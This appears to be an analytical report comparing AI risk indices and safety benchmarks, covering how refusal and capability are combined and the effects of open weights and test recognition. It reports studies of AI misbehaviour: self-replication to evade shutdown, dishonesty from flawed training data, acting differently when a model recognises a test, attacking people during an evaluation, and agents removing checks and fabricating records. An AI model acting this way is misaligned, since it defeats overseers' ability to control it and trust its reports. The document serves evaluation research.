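| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | Agents often adopted unsafe shortcuts as they built up memories and tools |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Flaws in 1% to 5% of training data were enough to cause wider dishonesty |
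| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Best model moved itself out of reach of a shutdown process in 70% of runs |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Models shifted opinions in 82% to 99% of attempts |
| Biological and chemical | Most possibly yellow | No update |
| Collusion between agents | No zone | No update |

No model crossed a red line in 2025. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, but they wanted more detailed study before drawing a firmer conclusion. An average would have hidden that uncertainty by combining it with the firmer results on other risks.

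The 2026 figures are harder to use because the summary table no longer gives zones. Some also sound more alarming than they are. The persuasion figure counts any shift in the intended direction, however small. In the self-replication test, an automated process kept shrinking a service that the agent had been told to keep running, so copying itself elsewhere was partly a way to follow its instructions. The 70% result came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by then, and most of the 21 model versions tested never finished copying themselves.

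AI45Lab's cyber results are inconsistent. According to its summary, no model got past professional-grade defences, but its table lists a score of 0.333 on defended targets for three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the yellow line depended on whether a model could beat such defences, these three models would be in the green zone according to the summary but in the yellow zone according to the table.

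Liu and colleagues concluded that current risks were manageable and that the threat of advanced autonomous cyberattacks remained low. They stopped testing on January 31, 2026, and GPT-5.2 was the newest OpenAI model they included. Just over six months later, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. The two organisations use different thresholds, so this doesn't show that the Shanghai results were wrong at the time, but a green rating from early 2026 is weak evidence about the models people were using by the end of the year.

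## Combining what a model can do with what it refuses to do

A language model that knows nothing about weapons is no use to someone building a weapon, even if it tries to answer every question about them. A model that could give expert help with any of those questions is also no use to that person as long as it keeps refusing.

A refusal test gives the first model the worst possible score and the second a perfect one, and a test of hazardous knowledge does the reverse. Both models therefore average 50 out of 100. The table adds two more imaginary models for comparison. A higher ignorance score means the model knows less about weapons, so higher is safer in the first three columns of numbers.

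| Model | Refusal score | Ignorance score | Average | Harmful requests it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, refuses nothing | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0% |
| Knows everything, refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Knows half the answers, refuses half the time | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25% |
| Knows everything, refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The average can't tell the third model from the two harmless ones. The last column can, because it multiplies:

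Harmful help = capability × (1 − refusal rate)

Misuse requires a model that is able to help and also does so, and if either factor is zero, so is the product.

The 25% for the third model is correct only if its refusals are unrelated to its knowledge. The model would help with none of the questions if it refused exactly the ones it could answer, and with 50% if it refused only the ones it couldn't. To find out which is true, testers have to measure knowledge and refusal on the same questions.

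### When refusing everything looks safe

EuroSafeAI's dashboard includes MITRE False Refusal, a test of over-refusal in which models lose marks for refusing to answer legitimate security questions. The dashboard shows the result but doesn't count it towards the grade. Emmerson and colleagues explain that the test doesn't reflect the risk being measured, and note that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offence.

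Adding the test of legitimate questions to the grade would reward models that answer everything. Mistral's score for cyber offence would rise from 10.2 to 32.4 because its models answer nearly all the legitimate questions, but they also answer nearly all the harmful ones. For an index of risk, it is better to show the test result beside the grade.

Combining scores on the two kinds of question can still show how well a model tells them apart. The table uses the false-refusal test and a test of harmful requests, both based on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. The last column adds the two scores and subtracts 100, much as medical researchers do to rate a diagnostic test. Refusing everything and answering everything would both give 0.

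| Developer | Harmful requests (higher is safer) | Legitimate questions (higher is more helpful) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 68.4 | 76.9 | 45.3 |
| Anthropic | 73.4 | 54.6 | 28.0 |
| Z.ai | 48.5 | 75.8 | 24.3 |
| Google | 46.9 | 76.3 | 23.2 |
| OpenAI | 55.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 |
| Alibaba | 27.5 | 85.0 | 12.5 |
| Meta | 14.1 | 88.8 | 2.9 |
| Mistral | 3.1 | 98.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek | 7.5 | 90.6 | −1.9 |

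Anthropic's models are the safest on harmful requests but the most likely to refuse legitimate ones. xAI's are nearly as safe and much more helpful. The models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek barely distinguish between harmful and legitimate requests. All these scores use the worst-case setting, which lowers both columns, so the models probably distinguish them better in ordinary use. The last column gives refusing to help a student the same weight as helping an attacker, so it doesn't measure risk.

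### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI's monitoring platform combines a Capability Score and a Safety Score into a Risk Index for each domain. The capability tests include exploiting software vulnerabilities and troubleshooting biological protocols. The safety tests include refusing harmful scientific questions and resisting jailbreaks. Refusals matter less for loss of control. There, the platform uses the MASK honesty test as an early warning sign.

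The first report, on the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen over the previous year in every domain:

| Domain | Rise in the record Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

A record can't fall, so these figures don't show that the typical model became more dangerous. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four domains. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in three of them, while Grok rose sharply in loss of control. The percentages are also hard to compare between domains, because a 10-point rise is 50% when it starts from 20 but only 17% when it starts from 60.

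Growing capability probably explains much of the increase. The best score on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. In biology, many models had weak safeguards to begin with. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful questions, and 35% refused less than 20% of them.

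Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example:

| Imaginary model | Capability Score | Safety Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | Yes |
| Q | 80 | 60 | Yes |
| R | 60 | 30 | Yes |
| S | 50 | 50 | No, because R is more capable and less safe |

The frontier doesn't depend on how much weight capability and safety get. Under any formula in which risk rises with capability and falls with safety, R is riskier than S, and the riskiest model is on the frontier. The frontier is therefore a good way to choose which models to examine first.

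Being on the frontier is a poor test of whether a model is dangerous. The frontier always includes the most capable model, even if it is very safe, and the least safe model, even if it can do very little. It would therefore include both of the harmless models at the start of this section. Most of the models on Concordia AI's frontier in 2025 were reasoning models, as one would expect if they were there because they were the most capable.

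A later edition of the report, for the first quarter of 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a "key threshold". That is a much bigger change than the 17% to 50% in the first report. But the company had launched version 2.0 of the platform less than a month earlier, so new tests or a new way of calculating the index may account for some of the increase. An index that jumps when a model crosses a threshold can also rise a lot after a small change in ability.

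### How EuroSafeAI counts capability

EuroSafeAI's published grades ignore capability, but a slider on the dashboard lets readers include it. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

score(*w*) = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the model's safety score, *c* is its capability and *w* is the weight the reader gives to capability. Only behaviour counts at *w* = 0 and only capability counts at *w* = 1, where the least capable model gets the best score.

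Suppose one model has a safety score of 88 and a capability of 60, and a weaker model has a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20. At *w* = 0.5, their scores are

√(88 × 40) = 59.3 and √(60 × 80) = 69.3

The first model leads by 28 points when capability doesn't count and trails by 10 when capability has half the weight. Their scores are equal at a weight of about 0.36. No evidence shows what the right weight is, so a reader can make either model look safer by moving the slider.

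The next table compares the formula with the simple product from the start of the section, treating the safety score as a refusal rate.

| Model | Safety | Capability | EuroSafeAI score at *w* = 0.5 (higher is safer) | Harmful help (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger and more careful | 88 | 60 | 59.3 | 7.2% |
| Weaker and less careful | 60 | 20 | 69.3 | 8.0% |
| Knows nothing, refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
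| Knows everything, refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The product rates the first two models as almost equally dangerous and the last two as harmless, but EuroSafeAI's formula gives the last two the worst possible score. The formula gives a high score only to models that do well on both incapability and refusal, although either one can make a model safe.

A good argument for marking down the expert model is that its refusals might fail. That argument doesn't apply to the model that knows nothing, because it would be harmless even without safeguards. A formula that multiplied capability by the chance that safeguards fail would treat both cases more sensibly.

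Emmerson and colleagues take *c* from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score for general ability. General ability is relevant to many kinds of harm because planning and using tools would help with most of them, and the score may reflect dangerous abilities that no one has thought to test. But removing hazardous virology from a model's training data would reduce *c* little or not at all, and a model that improved only at ordinary office work could look more dangerous.

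WMDP, the dashboard's test of hazardous knowledge, is too easy for current models to be a good replacement for 100 − *c* in the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If its reversed scores were used there, Meta would move from seventh to fourth at *w* = 0.5. Meta's 9.9 is only about six points above Alibaba's 3.6, but a geometric mean responds to ratios, so it counts as nearly three times as good. A useful capability term needs a test that still separates the leading models, such as one on troubleshooting experiments.

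### Scoring each answer for severity and harm

SciHazard, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory, measures refusal and ability on the same questions. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, describe 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law, and another 600 legitimate questions that use similar vocabulary, as a check on over-refusal. Each answer to a hazardous question gets a score:

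*S* = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*) / 8

*H* is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. *E* is how practical the answer is, and *N* is how much danger it adds beyond public information, both from 1 to 4.

An AI model rates *E* with a checklist written for each question, which rules out a high rating for any answer that lacks an essential item. For *N*, the system picks out up to ten technical claims and searches for them online. It also considers how hard it would be to put scattered facts together, so an answer can add danger even if every fact in it is public. A separate AI reviewer makes the final decision on each rating.

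| Severity of question | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refusal | 0 |
| 5 | Useless answer (*E* = 1, *N* = 1) | 1.25 |
| 1 | Practical and new (*E* = 4, *N* = 4) | 1.00 |
| 3 | Practical but easy to find (*E* = 4, *N* = 1) | 1.88 |
| 5 | Practical and new (*E* = 4, *N* = 4) | 5.00 |

Because *E* and *N* start at 1 rather than 0, a useless answer still gets a quarter of the maximum score. A model with no relevant knowledge that answers every question would therefore look more dangerous than an expert-level model that always refuses. Starting both ratings at 0 would fix this.

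The severity scale is a bigger obstacle to using the score for catastrophic risk. Level 3 covers serious lawbreaking and harm to individuals, while level 5 covers catastrophes. The formula counts a level 5 answer only five-thirds as much as an equally helpful level 3 answer, so a model that helped with two crimes against individuals would score worse than one that helped with a single catastrophe.

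Splitting harm into parts made the ratings more consistent. Three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise rated answers to 173 questions, spending about an hour and a half on each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.57 when they gave one overall rating for harm, but 0.81 for practicality and 0.77 for added danger. Agreement on the combined score was 0.83, probably partly because each question's severity was the same for all three raters. The automated score's agreement with the experts was 0.77, compared with 0.41 for the best existing method.

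Li and colleagues tested 31 systems and found that deep research agents, which search for sources and compile long reports, had a mean score 32.3% higher than ordinary language models. The agents refused less often and gave more practical answers. A refusal rate measured in a chat window may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour as a research agent.

### Reporting the parts separately

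FUSE, a framework from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, keeps knowledge, defence and harm apart. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, report four results for each model:

- **Knowledge:** how well it answers multiple-choice questions about a hazardous field, with an adjustment for how difficult each question is.
- **Defence:** how well it holds out against an AI attacker over several rounds of conversation.
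- **Non-compliance rate:** the share of harmful requests that end without harmful content.
- **Severity:** how usable the harmful content is when the model does produce it.

FUSE argues, correctly, that adding the results together would be meaningless because their units differ. Some of them can sensibly be multiplied, though, and FUSE itself calculates expected harm by multiplying how often a model complies by how severe the result is. Suppose model X complies with 10% of requests and has a severity of 80, while model Y complies with 40% and has a severity of 20. Both have an expected harm of 8. Someone who can make many attempts would still get more from X, since one detailed answer may be worth more than several vague ones. This difference is visible only when compliance and severity are reported separately.

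Multiplying by severity also requires accurate severity scores, not just a correct ranking. When three experts checked FUSE's AI judge, it had ranked answers by harm roughly correctly but scored them 18.4 points too high on a 100-point scale. Subtracting 18.4 from both severities would leave X with an expected harm of about 6.2 and Y with 0.6, so two models that had looked equally dangerous would differ by a factor of nearly ten. Jin and colleagues sensibly use the judge only to rank models.

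In tests of 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks, scores for knowledge, defence and severity (how usable the harmful answers were) often diverged. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in defence, and those with strong defences didn't give less usable answers when they complied. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, while severity stayed within a range of 8.6 points. A developer that had improved its refusals could look safer over this period, even though its models had more knowledge and their harmful answers were no less usable.

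A regulator still has to turn such a profile into a decision, and one option is to set separate triggers. The European Commission's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the EU's AI Act, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. This avoids the need for a formula that weighs refusal against ability, but someone still has to decide where to set the triggers.

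### Biological tools

Some AI systems have no refusals to measure. Specialised biological tools, for example, design proteins or predict how a virus might mutate. Many take biological data as input rather than requests in plain language, so they can't decline a request as a chatbot can. They would also do badly on a test of general intelligence, and a formula like EuroSafeAI's could wrongly count that low score as a sign of safety.

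The RAND Corporation and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading AI biological tools for their Global Risk Index. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the index as an evaluation of dual-use potential and dangerous capabilities. They designated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these can perform functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 were in neither group.

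The ratings start from what a tool could contribute to misuse, not from how it responds to a harmful request. That is right for tools that don't refuse requests, but the three broad bands can't show how much more dangerous one Red tool is than another.

Risk also depends on how easily people can get a tool. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the report of that name, says that 61.5% of high-risk tools are fully open source, which would be 8 of the 13, and that only 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguards. RAND is developing an observatory that will assess accessibility along with capability and misuse potential, and update its ratings as new tools appear. It also plans a calculator that will let developers estimate the risk of their own tools from the tools' characteristics and release plans. Since developers will supply the inputs, RAND is right to say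 that the result won't be a safety certificate.

### What open weights do to a refusal score

Retraining can remove the refusals of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person can do this and then share the altered version with many others. The developer can't withdraw the weights, see how people use them or make anyone install a fix. Refusals can also weaken by accident when someone retrains a model on harmless data.

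The earlier product can take this into account with one more term:

Harmful help = capability × (1 − *d* × refusal rate)

Here *d* is the share of would-be misusers who can't get a version without refusals. The stronger model in the EuroSafeAI example has a capability of 60 and a refusal rate of 88%. Its harmful help is 7.2% if no misusers can get such a version, 33.6% if half can, and 60% if all can. For the weaker model, the figures are 8%, 14% and 20%. A more capable model therefore relies more on its refusals to keep risk low, and open release makes it less certain that those refusals will stay in place.

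The value of *d* isn't always zero. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect most of the risk from those models to come from well-resourced groups. This barrier weakens as hardware gets cheaper, and people who can get a ready-made version without refusals don't need to retrain the model themselves.

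A score based on the model as its developer released it doesn't account for someone later removing its safeguards. Concordia AI's 2025 report found that open and closed models were generally about equally safe, except in biology, where open models did worse. But two models with the same Safety Score can pose different risks if anyone can remove the safeguards from one of them.

In EuroSafeAI's worst-case setting, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120b scored 65.9 and its closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.4. The dashboard therefore shows them as about equally safe, even though GPT-oss would lose most of its score if someone retrained it to comply with every request. Making capability count for more wouldn't fix this, because the formula doesn't include whether a model's weights are public.

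Retraining a model to remove its refusals can have a large effect on its developer's rank. Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its leading models, has an overall EuroSafeAI score of 59.3. If retraining cut its scores for cyber offence and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to zero, the overall score would fall to 28.3, with the other two categories unchanged. On the CAIS index, by contrast, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 already answers 98.4% of the hazardous virology questions, so losing its remaining refusals would add only 0.3 points to its average.

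The open-weight framework, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, recommends that developers set more conservative capability triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones, even though Z.ai releases such models itself. Developers would apply these triggers before release. Under that rule, a high refusal rate would do much less to offset a dangerous capability, because the refusals might not last once the weights are public.

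## Whether the number tracks catastrophic risk

When it launched its dashboard, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that Claude Opus 4.5 was "the safest frontier model" because it had the lowest average on the six tests. The same newsletter mentions that Anthropic's audit had found some dishonesty in the model and a tendency to notice when it was being tested.

"Safest" is a claim about the world outside the tests. For a lower index to mean a lower risk of catastrophe, four things have to be true:

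- Each test measures what its name says.
- Models behave in use roughly as they do in tests.
- The tests cover the main ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.
- A lower score goes with a lower probability of disaster, or with less harm if one happens.

### Separating safety from capability

The case for using tests like these comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study written mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety. It checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that general capability doesn't already explain. The study took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and used principal component analysis to turn them into one capability score per model. This score is the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, and it captured 71% of the variation between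 them.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed:

Capability correlation = rank correlation(capability score, safety score)

A correlation of 1 means that more capable models always score as safer, and −1 means that they always score as less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capability correlation |
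|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

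For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were therefore at least as good at measuring capability as a typical capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

Ren and colleagues treated any correlation with capability below 0.40 as low, including negative ones. That makes sense for preventing safetywashing, because greater capability won't improve a score that is negatively correlated with it. But a negative correlation can still be substantial. Machiavelli's was −0.50 in 2024, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse in its games.

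Machiavelli is the only one of the six CAIS components in the study. The researchers also tested calibration with the same kind of error measure as CAIS, but on an easier exam, and found a correlation of only 0.20 between accuracy and good calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, which CAIS uses, the correlation for the eight original models was 0.69, about the same as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. The miscalibration component therefore probably allows some of the safetywashing that CAIS wanted to prevent.

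Newer results mostly support the idea that safety and capability can be separated. Concordia AI found that reasoning models are about as safe as others. The two most capable models at the CAIS launch, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, ranked ninth and first on the Risk Index, so a developer can't reach the top through capability alone.

Catastrophic misuse depends on capability, as the WMDP result shows. Ren and colleagues themselves warn that more capable models bring a greater risk of weapons development, even if some of their safety properties improve. An index that leaves out capability can't measure that added risk. Between the dashboard's launch and May 2026, the best average on the Risk Index barely changed. Over roughly the same period, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major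 operating system and browser, with some runs costing less than $50. No component of the CAIS index measures the ability to find such flaws.

### Whether the tests measure what they name

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Anyone can check a thermometer against the freezing point of water, but safety benchmarks rarely have an equivalent check. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that only 38% of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for the distinction. The review also cites work by Bean and colleagues (2025), among others, that found similar problems across AI evaluation, including vague definitions and little justification for the chosen measure.

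Safety tests have an extra difficulty because they rely on a proxy for another proxy, and errors can enter at either step. To measure honesty, for example, testers write prompts that tempt a model to lie, then turn its replies into a percentage.

One check is whether tests of similar things agree. MASK and Machiavelli both measure deception, and their scores have a correlation of 0.54 across the eight models in the May 2026 table. That correlation depends heavily on Mistral, which did worst on both tests, and falls to 0.22 without it.

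Machiavelli measures how often a model deceives characters in text games, and TextQuests Harm measures how much harm it does in a different set of text games. Across eight models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.01. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion, and deception and harm aren't the same thing. Still, if both tests measured a general willingness to do wrong, their results should agree at least a little. More likely, each test mostly measures how a model plays a particular kind of game.

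No AI model has caused a catastrophe, so researchers cannot check whether models with worse scores go on to cause more of them. Nobody can therefore validate a catastrophic-risk index the way a bank validates a credit score, by comparing scores with later defaults.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can measure the right thing and still mislead if the model behaves differently in real use. Models now often notice that they are in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

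Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does. In its own audits, Anthropic checked models' internal activity for signs that they were treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 showed these signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

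Without that information, it is hard to compare two models. Imagine that two models both misbehave in 30% of real situations and in 10% of situations that they take for tests. If the first recognises 40% of its tests and the second recognises 90%, their test results will be

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22% and 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 12%

The second model looks almost twice as safe, but they are equally dangerous in use.

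This example assumes that models behave better when they suspect a test, which is the usual fear. An OpenAI study from November 2026 found the opposite. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, but only 5% to 24% of real ones.

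The models' success rate varied with what they thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, and so presumably distrusted the warning, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. A model's score could therefore change by tens of points because it got better at guessing the test's purpose. But the wrong guesses may have come from harder cases, and the researchers caution that they could match test and real situations only approximately.

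No simple correction would work for the CAIS index, because recognising a test could improve a model's score on some components and worsen it on others. A model that recognises a red-teaming exercise may treat instructions more cautiously, which would improve its score, but one that recognises it is playing a game may deceive more freely because nobody gets hurt. Test recognition also affects comparisons over time. OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, so a fixed set of tests may gradually measure something different.

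Bad behaviour in a test deserves attention even when the model believes the situation isn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which the model attacked real people during an evaluation after reasoning, without good grounds, that they were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation. For the same reason, a high score on Machiavelli is somewhat more worrying than the benchmark's fictional setting suggests.

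The format of a test matters too. In the review of 210 benchmarks, 68% use single exchanges with a model. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in practice, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. This criticism would apply to the virology component of the Risk Index, which is a refusal rate.

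### Risks the tests leave out

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how well popular benchmarks cover the risks that European regulators care about. They took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had an AI model sort them by the 13 capabilities and nine propensities listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They checked the sorting against human labels on a sample of 597 questions.

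On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% were about its reliability. The other 20 items on the list accounted for the remaining 7%. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or carrying out AI research without human help, three abilities that matter most for loss of control.

These figures come from an unusual selection of tests. MMLU, which tests general knowledge and so has no questions on self-replication, supplied 59% of the questions. Prandi and colleagues included no benchmark designed specifically to measure dangerous capabilities. The study shows that popular benchmarks can't replace a risk assessment, but suitable tests may still exist.

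Only one of the six, Humanity's Last Exam, is also in the CAIS index. The table shows a similar check of the CAIS components against the Code's four main risks.

| Risk | Most relevant CAIS components | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Virology refusals | Everything except virology, and how useful the answers are |
| Cyber offence | None specifically | Ability to find and exploit software flaws |
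| Harmful manipulation | MASK and Machiavelli, indirectly | Whether the model can influence people |
| Loss of control | MASK, Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm, indirectly | Evading oversight, self-replication and AI research |

Agent Red Teaming is somewhat relevant to every row, since an agent that breaks its rules under attack could be misused for many purposes. Miscalibration has little to do with any row.

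The Risk Index's most serious omission is cyber offence. OpenAI has already treated one of its models as reaching the Critical level in that field, and a model could reach that level without any change in its Risk Index. EuroSafeAI's index is better because it includes all four risks, although its rating for loss of control depends on a single graded test.

Any fixed list will miss some failures. Only two of the 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* looked for unforeseen problems, and another 33 looked for new examples of known ones. OpenAI has started a more open-ended search, giving AI agents a large computing budget to look for bad behaviour in other models. Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and making up records. These findings are valuable but hard to turn into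 a ranking, because a longer or luckier search will find more.

### Estimating harm directly

Even with perfect tests, nobody could say how much the chance of a catastrophe changes when the CAIS index falls from 50 to 40, because the scale has no units of risk. Safety engineers, by contrast, usually decide first how low the probability of a dangerous failure has to be, and then estimate whether the system meets that target.

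Applied to AI, this means describing a scenario, splitting it into steps, and estimating how much a model changes the chance of success at each step. Test results help with those estimates. An expert might be asked, for example, how likely a beginner is to produce a workable plan with a model that gets 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The general formula is

Expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm from each success

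Here is an example with imaginary figures, in which 100 people attempt a biological attack over ten years:

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20% | 50% |
| Obtaining materials | 10% | 12% |
| Laboratory work | 5% | 7% |
| All three | 0.10% | 0.42% |

Without AI, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. With AI, it is 0.42. If each success killed 1,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 420. Safeguards fit in easily. If refusals kept nine in ten of these people from getting any help, the expected number of successes would be

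0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.13

The model in this example is still dangerous, but most of the added risk is gone. An index that averages refusals with exam confidence can't show this.

Splitting a scenario into steps also shows which evidence matters most. The increase from 5% to 7% for laboratory work matches the best estimate from the large laboratory trial described earlier, in which AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Using the ends of that range instead gives 0.22 or 0.79 expected successes with AI. Another trial would narrow the range more than another thousand written questions would. But according to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run a trial of this kind on any of the flagship models in its summer 2026 review.

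*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* estimates the cost of everyday harms by combining how often a model fails a benchmark, how often harmful requests come up in real use, and data on how much such harms tend to cost. For a medium-sized platform, the expected cost is roughly $10,000 a year. The review also found that two systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in risk once it accounted for real use. For example, a model that fails on 10% of harmful requests will do ten times as much harm on a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful as on one where one in 10,000 is.

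That method needs records of past harm, which exist for ordinary abuse but not for AI-enabled catastrophes. Experts have to make estimates instead, and these can be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial, forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the share of people who finished the core tasks, but AI made no detectable difference.

Errors also multiply. If an expert overestimates the probability of each of three steps by a factor of two, the final probability is eight times too high. The result leaves out every scenario nobody thought of, and a figure like 0.42 looks more precise than it is. Publishing a detailed model of an attack could help an attacker, so outsiders may not be able to check the most important parts.

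Comparing two AI models is easier than estimating the total risk, because some of the least certain figures cancel out. In the example, AI makes success 4.2 times as likely regardless of how many people try or how many each attack would kill. A risk model might therefore rank two AI systems by danger with some confidence, while giving only a very rough estimate of how dangerous either one is.

Building a risk model also requires stating assumptions, which others can then dispute. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that companies' safety thresholds are rarely quantitative, which leaves outsiders unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold such as "no more than a 1% increase in the expected number of attacks" would be hard to verify, but it would make clear what the company was promising.

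### What graders and readers do with the number

The Future of Life Institute gives its expert graders the CAIS scores under "Current Harms", a domain for demonstrated safety outcomes. The scores aren't part of the evidence for "Existential Safety" or "Risk Assessment", the domains closest to catastrophic risk. The placement is sensible but fits poorly with the name "Risk Index".

The CAIS scores have little formal influence on a company's overall grade. If the graders counted all nine indicators in the domain equally, the scores would account for 1/54 of the grade, or just under 2%.

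The grades for Current Harms suggest that the experts looked well beyond the benchmarks:

| Company | Position on the CAIS index | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2 | C |
| xAI | 3 | F |
| Z.ai | 4 | C- |
| Alibaba | 5 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | C |
| DeepSeek | 7 | D- |
| Mistral | 8 | F |

Without xAI and Google DeepMind, the two rankings would agree. xAI failed mainly because of reports that people had used Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children, and none of the six tests covers such misuse. The Future of Life Institute says that readers should treat benchmark results as "a floor rather than a comprehensive picture", and its reviewers described passing such tests as "basic functionality". The CAIS scores do little harm and some good when used this way, because experts with other evidence can overrule them.

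Mistral objects to the institute's whole approach. It told Axios that the report penalises open models, though businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That is a fair point about a company running a customer service agent, but it doesn't address catastrophic misuse, because someone planning an attack won't add safety controls.

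Most people who see a safety score have much less information than the institute's experts. The fuller results of EuroSafeAI's survey give some idea of what these people conclude from the score. Participants rated 13 statements about the dashboard from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many gave a 4 or 5 to some of the statements.

| What the participant reported understanding | Gave a 4 or 5 (of 21) | Average rating |
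|---|---|---|
| Whether a higher or lower score is better | 20 | 4.62 |
| Whether the score is an average or a worst case | 17 | 4.19 |
| Where to find sources, methods and limitations | 15 | 3.76 |
| Whether a total score is enough to call a company safe | 12 | 3.67 |
| What missing results mean | 12 | 3.62 |
| What the score does not represent | 10 | 3.24 |

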